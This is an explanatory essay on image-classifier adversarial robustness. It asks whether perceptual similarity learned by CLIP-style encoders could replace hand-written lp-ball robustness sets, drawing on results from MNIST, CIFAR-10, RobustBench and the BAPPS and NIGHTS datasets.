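# Can Perceptual Similarity Learned by CLIP-Style Models Replace Hand-Specified Robustness Sets?

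## Robustness sets, CLIP and the proposal to learn the set

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. If it labels a photograph of a red fox "red fox", it should keep that answer when someone slightly brightens the photograph or turns it two degrees, but not when someone paints a cat over the fox. People may disagree about other changes, such as recolouring the coat grey, which leaves a fox in the picture but perhaps not a red one. A *robustness set*, also called a threat model or a perturbation set, contains the altered versions of an input on which a model has to keep its answer, so choosing one means deciding all such cases.

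Researchers usually define the robustness set by hand, as a rule about pixels, and such rules match human perception poorly. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, after training it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Images that CLIP represents as similar often look similar to people. If CLIP and its successors have learned which images people treat as the same, they could perhaps replace the hand-written rules.

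### Attacks and the sets that bound them

Robustness sets are used to define *adversarial examples*. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the broadest definition, in which an adversarial example is any input constructed to make a classifier's answer differ from the true label. For pictures, the true label is whatever people would say. Nobody can ask people at every step of a computation, so most research uses a narrower definition. It starts from an image x that the model classifies correctly, defines a robustness set S(x) around it, and counts any image in S(x) that gets a different answer as adversarial. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, this assumes that every image in S(x) has the same true label as x.

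The usual choice for S(x) is an ℓp ball, which Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write as

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }

Here δ is the change to the image, with one number for each colour value. Its size is ‖δ‖p, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

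A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, and image files usually store each as one of 256 levels. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 4/255 allows all the values to change at once, each by up to four levels. If every value changes by the full four levels, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 6.1 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). An ℓ2 ball of that radius also allows about a dozen pixels to change from black to white while the rest stay the same.

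The fox's ℓ∞ ball holds up to 9^150,528 storable images, a number with more than 140,000 digits. Researchers can test a model on changed images drawn without regard to the model and count the right answers, which gives its *average-case robustness*. They do this with random noise, blur, sketches or new photographs of the same kinds of object. They can also search S(x) for the image on which the model does worst, which gives its *worst-case robustness*. The two results can differ greatly. If a model errs on one in a million images in the fox's set, a thousand random draws will miss the error 99.9% of the time and the model will look perfect, but the fox still counts as a failure in the worst case because the set contains an error.

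*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the set. It is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may cause errors that earlier ones did not.

To raise robust accuracy, developers mostly use *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

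min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer on x + δ moves away from the correct label y. S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over pairs (x, y) of images and labels from the data. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training on the images it produces. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moving back into S if the step has left it. Their network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

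The guarantee covers only the perturbations in S, so a badly chosen S makes it less useful. When Mądry and colleagues introduced the formula, they wanted S to capture perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural first choice and named more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

### CLIP and its distance

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the other does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on a matching task. Each training step takes N images with their N texts and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are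 at right angles. The N pairings of an image with its own text are real, and the other N² − N are false. The step then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the false ones. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairs per step.

For image i, the quantity to minimise is

−log( exp(s · cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cᵢⱼ) )

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i with text j, and s is a scale factor that training adjusts along with everything else, up to a ceiling of 100. The full loss averages this over the batch, does the same with images and texts exchanged, and takes the mean of the two. This kind of training, which pulls matching items together and pushes the others apart, goes by the name *contrastive*.

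The trained model can also be used as a classifier. To label the fox, a user writes one sentence for each candidate, such as "A photo of a red fox", embeds the sentences and picks the one most similar to the image. Suppose the similarity is 0.28 for the fox and 0.25 for a coyote. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so the difference of 0.03 becomes 3, and the odds of fox over coyote are e³, or about 20 to 1. Researchers call this method *zero-shot* classification because the model has not been trained on the task's own labelled examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of photograph.

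The image encoder can also compare two pictures directly. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, define the distance as

d(x, x') = √(1 − cosine similarity of the embeddings of x and x')

If the fox photograph and a darkened copy have a cosine similarity of 0.92, then d = √0.08, or about 0.28. The largest possible value is √2. The square root makes d satisfy the triangle inequality, under which going through a third point can't be shorter than going directly. For three embeddings in a plane, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the two 30-degree steps would measure 0.13 each without the root and the direct distance 0.50, so the two steps together would be shorter. With the root, the steps measure 0.37 each and the direct distance is 0.71, so the inequality holds. Even so, Croce and colleagues call d a pseudometric,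 a distance that can be zero between two different things. If the encoder gives two pictures the same embedding, d is zero even if people see a difference.

CLIP's training never compares two images with each other. Two images end up close together because similar texts accompany them. Radford and colleagues specified only one harmless change to an image, a random square crop, so CLIP had to learn any others from the way people write about pictures. This makes CLIP's distance look promising, since nobody had to specify those changes by hand. It is also a reason for caution, because "a fox in the snow" fits many photographs that no one would mistake for one another.

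### The implicit form: a robust model and no set

In the implicit version of the proposal, the hope is that broad training on images and text makes a model robust by itself. The model would recognize what people see in an image, so developers could train it without a robustness set.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the AI safety community has often assumed that robustness would arrive naturally as systems became more capable. It describes as a "glimmer of hope" the possibility that a human-level system might learn representations as good as a person's and be no easier to fool, but goes on to question this. FAR.AI's researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go is very different from image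 recognition, and the essay leaves open the possibility that general systems at human level might be robust even though narrow ones were not. In vision, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports as "conventional wisdom" that larger datasets and more sophisticated training objectives should bring greater robustness, and disputes it. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of only about three percentage points in the share of correct answers that the study's image alterations overturned. Most of those alterations (masks, noise, changes of style) were the same for every model, so the results mainly concern average-case robustness.

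Radford and colleagues claimed less for CLIP than the proposal requires. They found that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other collections of natural pictures, such as sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions. They distinguished this from robustness to adversarial attacks, and noted that techniques that help with artificially altered images often don't consistently help with natural ones. There is no reason to expect gains on natural images to carry over to altered ones more reliably.

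Only worst-case results would count as evidence, then. An unmodified CLIP-style model would have to keep a high robust accuracy against strong attacks in several different kinds of sets, without having trained on any of them. It would also help if that accuracy rose with the scale of training. The implicit form can remove the set from training but not from testing, because reporting a robust accuracy requires saying which changes the attacker was allowed to make. This makes the hope much easier to refute than to confirm, since failure on one set of changes that everybody accepts as harmless would refute it, while success on five sets would be little evidence of success on a sixth.

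Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (January 2021) reported the first informal test, within about a week of CLIP's release. CLIP labelled 87.37% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with no training on them. Fort then altered images step by step to raise CLIP's probability for a wrong label he had chosen. The probability typically passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the images still looked much the same to him. An airplane altered to be classified as a "frog" was also classified as a "toad" when he reworded the labels. Fort gave no fixed bound and no robust accuracy, so this is a demonstration more than a measurement, but it counts against the implicit form.

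### The explicit form: the distance as the set

The explicit form of the proposal keeps the robustness set but defines it with a network. It replaces the pixel bound with d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a learned distance, and developers attack and train the model within that set.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) put this most clearly in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They start with an ideal perceptual distance d*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell them apart. An attacker may use any image with d* ≤ ε*. Nobody can compute d*, so they replace it with LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of an image classifier, and run both the attack and the training inside the resulting set. Their ideal covers only changes that people cannot see, so it excludes a bright sticker in the corner of the fox photograph, even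 though the photograph still shows a red fox.

Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, used an encoder closer to CLIP. Their encoder, SimCLR, also learned contrastively, but from images alone. Distances in its embedding correlated with how often people noticed an attack (0.854, over averages for each type and strength of attack). They suggested that the distance could be useful in adversarial training, but left this to future work. Wong and Kolter had asked more generally how to make models robust "without a predefined perturbation set". They collected pairs of original and altered images and trained a generator to produce more alterations of the same kind. None of these works makes the claim for CLIP, but Laidlaw and colleagues do say that other neural distances could replace theirs, so extending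 the claim to CLIP is a small step.

Wong and Kolter also proposed two tests for a learned set. The first, the *necessary subset* property, requires the set to contain a close approximation of every real alteration in the data, which matters for worst-case use. The second, *sufficient likelihood*, applies if the set comes with probabilities. It requires real alterations to be likely under them, which matters when developers only want to sample extra training images. The first test is too weak on its own, since a set containing every possible image would pass it. A usable set must also exclude images in which people see something else, including the images an attacker would find. An attacker who maximises the loss over S(x) is searching for errors in the distance as well as in the classifier, and the resulting images may be very unlike the pairs on which researchers compare the distance with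 human judgement. A high correlation with human judgement is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. Better evidence would be a model that trained inside the learned set and then withstood new kinds of attack, together with a failure by determined attackers to find images that are close by d but look different to people, or far apart by d but look the same.

Someone must still choose the network and the number ε, and the choice of ε matters more than it may seem. The fox image from earlier had a similarity of 0.28 to its own sentence and 0.25 to the coyote's. If the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, the image's label could change to coyote after its embedding moves a distance d of about 0.034, when its cosine similarity with the original embedding is still 0.999. The darkened copy, at a distance of 0.28, was eight times as far away and might well have kept its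 label. CLIP's classifier can therefore fail on an image that CLIP's distance correctly places next to the original. This is a failure of the implicit form but not the explicit form, because a set of radius 0.05 would contain the image and adversarial training could use it. The explicit form may fail too if an invisible change can move the embedding much further than 0.05.

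## Where hand-specified sets go wrong

An ℓp ball around the fox photograph leaves out many harmless changes, after which the picture still shows a red fox. If the photograph shifts one pixel to the left, a pixel on the border between dark fur and snow may go from nearly black to nearly white, a change of some 200 levels, while an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 4/255 allows only four. Brightening the whole photograph by 5% of the range, which moves every value by about 13 levels, also takes it out of the ball, as does tinting the snow blue.

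A larger radius would include these pictures, but also pictures of other things. Tramèr and colleagues show this with two photographs from ImageNet. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one and a hermit crab with a strawberry in the other, and the ℓ2 lengths of these changes were 19 and 22. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 13 levels is a change of length 19.8, so by the ℓ2 norm, a slightly brighter goldfinch is further from the original than the picture with the pineapple is. The same problem arises in any collection with small objects, because covering one up changes few pixels.

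### Why one radius cannot remove both errors

A ball that doesn't match human judgments of similarity leads to two kinds of error. Both are defined relative to an image x on which the model's answer, f(x), agrees with the label people would give, O(x). A *sensitivity error* is an image x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε on which the model changes its answer, f(x*) ≠ f(x), although people see no relevant change. An *invariance error* is an image x* within the same distance of x on which the model keeps its answer, f(x*) = f(x), although people now see a different class, O(x*) ≠ O(x). Images in which people see no class don't count as invariance errors.

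Let ε* be the length of the smallest change that makes people see another class. For the goldfinch, ε* is at most 19, because the pineapple is that close. Suppose it is exactly 19 and a developer wants the model to keep its answer within a radius ε:

- If ε is below 19, the ball excludes the pineapple, but it also excludes the brighter goldfinch. Training does nothing to stop a sensitivity error there.
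- If ε is between 19 and 19.8, the ball contains the pineapple and still excludes the brighter goldfinch, so both errors are possible.
- If ε is above 19.8, the ball contains both. A model that meets the requirement has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, which is an invariance error.

Choosing a separate radius for each photograph would not help, because the pineapple and the brighter goldfinch are both alterations of the same photograph. The argument applies to any distance, not just ℓ2, that puts some image of another class closer to the original than some image of the same class. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance misaligned, and prove that building an aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

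### Digits that changed their meaning inside the ball

To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a benchmark of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which models resisted substantial changes. Researchers commonly tested models on it at ε = 0.3 or 0.4. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw new strokes of brightness 0.4 on the black background.

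A program altered 100 randomly chosen test digits. For each one, it searched rotated (by up to 20 degrees), shifted (by up to six pixels), sheared or resized versions of the training digits with a different label, and picked the closest match. It then moved the test digit towards that match as far as ε allowed. For the ℓ∞ version, the researchers also chose which digits to aim for, so that a 1 always moved towards a 7 or a 4. The program never used a classifier, so the same altered digits could test every model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

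Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the digit's labels were the same and differed from the original. Everybody gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. At ε = 0.3 the program changed the label in 21% of cases and the researcher working by hand in 26%. At ε = 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. Another version of the program limited the number of changed pixels rather than the size of each change. It succeeded on 55% of the digits, and the successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

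The 88% figure is more informative for ε = 0.4, because the program was crude and its failures are weak evidence of what the ball contains. For most digits, the ball evidently contains an image that people read as another digit.

Zhang and colleagues had proved that for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within ε = 0.4 could make their model abandon the correct original label. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on their altered digits. On the digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with people on only 60% (63% in their detailed results). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the set it covered included images that people labeled differently from the originals.

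Such a model can still do well on ordinary test data, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a toy task. If we ignore some noisy extra features, each input has two numbers. The first is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first, but only because the people who collected the data removed unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second number scores close to 100%, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But a change slightly larger than 1/2 can flip the true label. With changes of up to ε = 0.99, the classifier's measured robust accuracy is therefore almost perfect, even though an attacker can always make its answer differ from the true label. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image may be a similar feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset, even after changes of 0.4, but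 is presumably a poor way to recognize 8s in general.

Adversarial training made invariance errors more common. On the program's successful alterations at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new label in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. The increase in invariance errors also extended further beyond the training radius than the protection against sensitivity errors did. Training at ε = 0.2 led to more invariance errors on digits altered by 0.3 or more, whereas the network trained at ε = 0.3 kept 92% robust accuracy at that radius but only 7% at 0.4. When the training attack also rotated and shifted the digits, models agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

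### Photographs at the standard radius

The MNIST radii are very large. A change of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 that researchers normally allow on CIFAR-10, so one could accept the MNIST study and still think the usual ball for photographs is safe.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe changes within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. At 32/255, the attack often changes the label people would give. One of their frogs looks somewhat like a deer after an attack at 16/255, but the standard method of adversarial training still trains the network to answer "frog". They blame such conflicts for a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. With the standard method, that accuracy was 81.1% for a network trained at 8/255 and 64.9% for one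 trained at 16/255.

Later work found invalid images at 8/255 too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved after a decade, and first considered whether researchers had simply used too little computation. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with the formula

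L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on a mixture of attacked and unaltered test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. With perfectly realistic training images, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

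The fit also helped them choose better training settings. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three percentage points above the previous record, after more than 10^21 arithmetic operations of training. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They are extrapolating across many orders of magnitude, so the 90% figure is a rough guide at best.

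Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the networks were responsible for the remaining 10%. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and marked each label as confident or not. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. People could not clearly make out anything in the others.

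Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the fit. This match is less impressive than it looks, partly because only three people were tested, all from the team. Their average implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. This was 25% lower than their score on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images too. So roughly a third of the missing 10 points probably comes from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack.

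The invalid images also explain only part of the networks' failures. Without them, the best network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, still a gap of about 17 points.

The finding seems to contradict Addepalli and colleagues, who considered changes within the same radius imperceptible. The results probably differ because the two groups attacked networks of different strength. Faint noise that doesn't alter what people see is enough to fool a weak network, but an attack on a strong network has to make the image resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more easily. The ball at 8/255 always contained the invalid images, but attacks rarely found them until the networks improved, so the faults of a hand-specified set matter more as models get better.

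The record has hardly moved since. In April 2026, RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such results, still listed 73.71% as the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The network Mądry and colleagues used to introduce adversarial training scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so robust accuracy rose by about 30 points in the six years to 2024. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, all from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer entries could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have lost interest in submitting. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still "nowhere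 near as robust as human vision".

Making a model robust inside the ball also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy on those images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

### Rules about rotation, colour and other changes

Some hand-specified sets are spatial rather than ℓp balls. A spatial set contains every version of an image rotated by up to a certain angle and shifted by up to a certain number of pixels. It covers the shifted fox, which is outside the pixel ball. It also has so few dimensions that a computer can try a fine grid of rotations and shifts. Tramèr and colleagues did this when testing their rotated and shifted digits, and ran a pixel attack on top of each combination.

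Recolouring sets change an image's hue and saturation but keep its brightness, so shapes stay visible. Zimmerli and colleagues report earlier work in which such changes reduced networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, and later work that combined hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in a single set. JPEG sets limit how much the numbers stored in a JPEG file can change. These numbers describe wave patterns in small blocks of the image, so the allowed changes look more like compression artefacts than noise.

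For their own tests, Zimmerli and colleagues also drew half-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and pasted in unrelated objects. They placed no limit on the size of the change, so they had to check in another way that the pictures kept their meaning. For one of the geometric patterns, they asked six people to sort masked photographs into ten classes. Their accuracy stayed above 93% even at the highest opacity.

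Each of these rules needs its own limits, and the right limits depend on the labels. Rotating a 6 by 20 degrees doesn't change its label, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Changing the hue of a car is harmless, but changing the hue of a fox might change its label, because ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes. Someone who knows the task can set sensible limits, but has to set them separately for every kind of change and sometimes for every class.

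A larger problem is that no hand-specified set is complete. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs with geometric masks and found that the resulting robustness carried over to masks of other shapes but not of other colours. Researchers have therefore built suites of *unforeseen* attacks, which test a model on kinds of change that were absent from its training. Training on one set can even make a model less robust to changes outside it. Tramèr and colleagues cite several studies in which robustness to ℓp noise came with less robustness to other small changes.

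### What writing the set by hand makes possible

Despite these faults, ℓp balls have remained the standard for a decade, partly because anyone can check whether an image belongs to the set. If no pixel value in the altered fox image differs from the original by more than four levels, the image is in the ball. People who disagree about a model's robustness can therefore still agree on which images are in the set.

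Moving an attack's image back into the set, which researchers call *projection*, is cheap as well. It replaces the change δ with the nearest change that the set allows. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection handles each value separately:

δᵢ ← min( max( δᵢ, −ε ), ε )

With ε = 8/255, projection reduces an 11-level change in a pixel value to 8 levels and leaves a 5-level change as it is. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on every training image, with one projection per step. Their best network was trained on 500 million samples, which required at least five billion projections. If a network measures the distance, no such formula for projection exists, so finding the nearest allowed image requires a separate search that runs the network at every step.

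The ball also stays the same whichever model researchers test, so a leaderboard can compare networks from 2018 with networks from 2024. When the stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's score, the new score was directly comparable with the earlier one because both attacks had searched the same set. Distance in the ball is computed by subtraction, so an attacker can't exploit errors in the measurement as they might if a network measured distance.

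Finally, simple rules allow proofs. If two values a and b each stay within ε of their originals, then 2a − b stays within 3ε of its original. A network can be certified by carrying such bounds through all its layers. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no image in the ball can change the answer, including images never tested in an attack. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and colleagues, whose MNIST model Tramèr and colleagues had examined. Its proven robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard gives no proven lower bound for the record holder, whose accuracy under attack is 73.71%.

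## How closely learned similarity matches human judgement

A learned distance lacks most of these conveniences, so it is only worth using if it matches human judgement much better than a pixel distance does. The usual check is the *two-alternative forced choice* test, or 2AFC. A person looks at a reference image and two alternatives and says which alternative is more like the reference. Researchers then compute the distance from the reference to each alternative. The score is how often the alternative with the smaller distance is the one people chose, and guessing gives 50%.

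Suppose we compare the fox photograph with two others, one showing the same fox facing the other way and one showing two foxes facing the original way. Only people's answers can settle which is closer, and those answers depend on what people attend to. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

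### Distorted patches and the LPIPS distance

To reduce this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, BAPPS, from patches of 64 by 64 pixels, in which people notice blur, noise and colour more than what the picture is about. Each triplet consists of an original patch and two altered versions. Some alterations are ordinary edits such as noise, blur, shifts and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs, and others are the outputs of 96 small neural networks meant to restore damaged patches. The test data also include the outputs of real software for enlarging images, filling in video frames, removing blur from video and colouring black-and-white photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made about 484,000 judgements, taking about three seconds for each, and five people judged every test triplet.

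The five judges often disagree, so a distance's score on each triplet is the share of judges who made the same choice. If four of them prefer one patch, choosing that patch scores 80% and choosing the other scores 20%. A person picked at random would score p² + (1 − p)² on average, where p is the share who prefer the first patch. That is 68% in this example. Over the whole test set it is 73.9%, which Zhang and colleagues give as the human score. A distance that always matched the majority would score higher, between 74% and 85%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the triplets. Euclidean distance between pixels scores 63.2%, and SSIM, a widely used formula that compares local image structure, scores 63.1%.

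Zhang and colleagues compared these formulas with LPIPS, the distance that Laidlaw and colleagues later used to define their robustness set. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run both patches through the same network and record the activations of several layers. Layer l gives a grid of Nₗ positions, with a list of numbers (one per *channel*) at each position.
2. Divide each list by its own Euclidean length.
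3. At each position, subtract one patch's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗᵢ − ŷ⁰ₗᵢ) ‖²

where ŷₗᵢ and ŷ⁰ₗᵢ are the rescaled lists for the two patches at position i of layer l, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

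Suppose a position has only two channels, and one patch produces the activations (3, 4) and the other (4, 3). Rescaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This equals 2 × (1 − 0.96), where 0.96 is the cosine similarity of the two lists. With all weights at 1, LPIPS therefore makes the same kind of comparison as CLIP's distance, but at every position of several layers instead of once at the end. Lowering the second weight to 0.5 reduces the contribution to 0.05.

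With all weights at 1, LPIPS on AlexNet, an early network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, scored 68.9%. Fitting the weights to human judgements helped a little. For VGG, another network, this meant learning 1,472 weights and raised the score on the outputs of real software by 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on human judgements worked better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but worse on the real software. Networks with random weights were hardly better than the pixel formulas, while networks trained on unlabelled pictures, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles, did about as well as those trained on labels. Agreement with people seems to be a by-product of learning visual tasks, which is the main reason to expect it from CLIP.

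A robustness set also needs distances that are comparable across reference images, which 2AFC doesn't test because it only compares two distances from the same reference. If someone multiplied every distance from the fox photograph by ten and left the distances from all other photographs alone, the score would stay the same, but no single ε would suit both the fox and the rest. Zhang and colleagues ran another test in which people saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. A good distance should be smaller for the pairs people confuse than for the pairs they tell apart, whatever the reference. Distances that did well on 2AFC generally did well on this test too, with a correlation of 0.928. The answers also show that the threshold of visibility is blurred. Among the pairs included to check attention, 80% were identical, but people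 answered "same" only 70.4% of the time, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different.

### Whole pictures and DreamSim

NIGHTS, the other main dataset, consists of complete synthetic images. *DiffSim* (2024) reports that it has 20,019 triplets, including 2,120 in the test set. Croce and colleagues say it tests similarity in pose, perspective, foreground colour, number of items and object shape. The examples of the two foxes and the fox facing the other way would suit this dataset. Unlike BAPPS, NIGHTS has one correct answer per triplet, so its scores are higher, and Croce and colleagues consider its difficulty limited.

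Fu and colleagues, who introduced NIGHTS, used it to make a distance measure called DreamSim. It joins the embeddings from three image encoders into one long list. Two of the encoders are CLIP models, from OpenAI and the open-source project OpenCLIP, and the third, DINO, learned from images alone. Fu and colleagues then tuned the encoders on NIGHTS triplets using LoRA, which keeps a network's original weights and trains a small correction to them. The tuning raised agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2%.

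Croce and colleagues tested these and other encoders with the distance d, computed from the final embedding:

| Encoder | Learned from | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | images and text (LAION-2B) | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images and text (LAION-2B) | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | images and text (LAION-2B) | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and text (OpenAI's data) | 81.7% | 65.6% |
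| DINO ViT-B/16 | images (ImageNet) | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | images (LVD-142M) | 85.7% | 67.2% |
| DreamSim, three encoders | both, then NIGHTS | 96.2% | 73.1% |

ViT stands for vision transformer. The letter gives its size, base or large, and the number is the width in pixels of the squares it divides the image into. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network similar in size to the base transformers.

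On BAPPS, CLIP ViT-B/16 closes about half of the gap between pixel distance and the human score. This matches AlexNet, which was trained on about 1.3 million photographs, compared with about two billion for this CLIP model. The comparison is slightly unfair to CLIP, because LPIPS draws on several layers, while Croce and colleagues used only the last, after enlarging the patches to 224 by 224 pixels. CLIP's score varies widely with the kind of alteration. It is 81.9% on the outputs of the restoring networks, 60.3% on colourised photographs and 55.5% on deblurred video, where guessing would score 50%. People probably disagree about deblurring, since none of the distances that Croce and colleagues tried scored above about 66% on it.

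### Whether the text helps

DINO ViT-B/16 and CLIP ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, but DINO matches human judgements on about 108 more of the 2,120 NIGHTS triplets. Before tuning, DreamSim's combination of DINO with two CLIP models matched them on 90.8%, only about 13 triplets more than DINO alone. Learning from text gave no advantage on this test. It may even be a handicap, because a caption such as "a fox in the snow" fits the picture whichever way the fox is facing.

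DINOv2 also learned without text, and from many more images than DINO, but its scores are close to CLIP's. The evidence for an advantage from learning from images alone therefore comes from a single model, and something else in DINO's training may explain its higher score. Tuning also removes most of the difference. When Fu and colleagues tuned the encoders separately on NIGHTS, DINO reached 94.5%, OpenAI's CLIP 93.9% and the OpenCLIP model 95.4%. CLIP's network evidently retains the information that people use in these judgements, but its distance before tuning gives that information too little weight.

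CLIP does better than DINO on tasks about what a picture shows. Croce and colleagues used both to search photographs for other views of the same landmark. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs come first in the results. On the easier version of a set of Paris photographs, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 74.3 and DINO scored 63.5. On the equivalent Oxford set, CLIP scored 47.2 and DINO scored 36.6.

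The *odd-one-out* test also rewards knowledge of categories. People see three pictures of different objects and choose the one that fits least. A distance can be used to make the same choice by finding the closest pair and picking the remaining picture, and chance accuracy is one in three. On THINGS, a dataset of such triplets, Croce and colleagues report 50.7% for an unmodified CLIP ConvNeXt-B. This is clearly better than chance but far below the scores on NIGHTS. Part of the shortfall must come from disagreement among people, since three unrelated objects often have no obvious odd one out.

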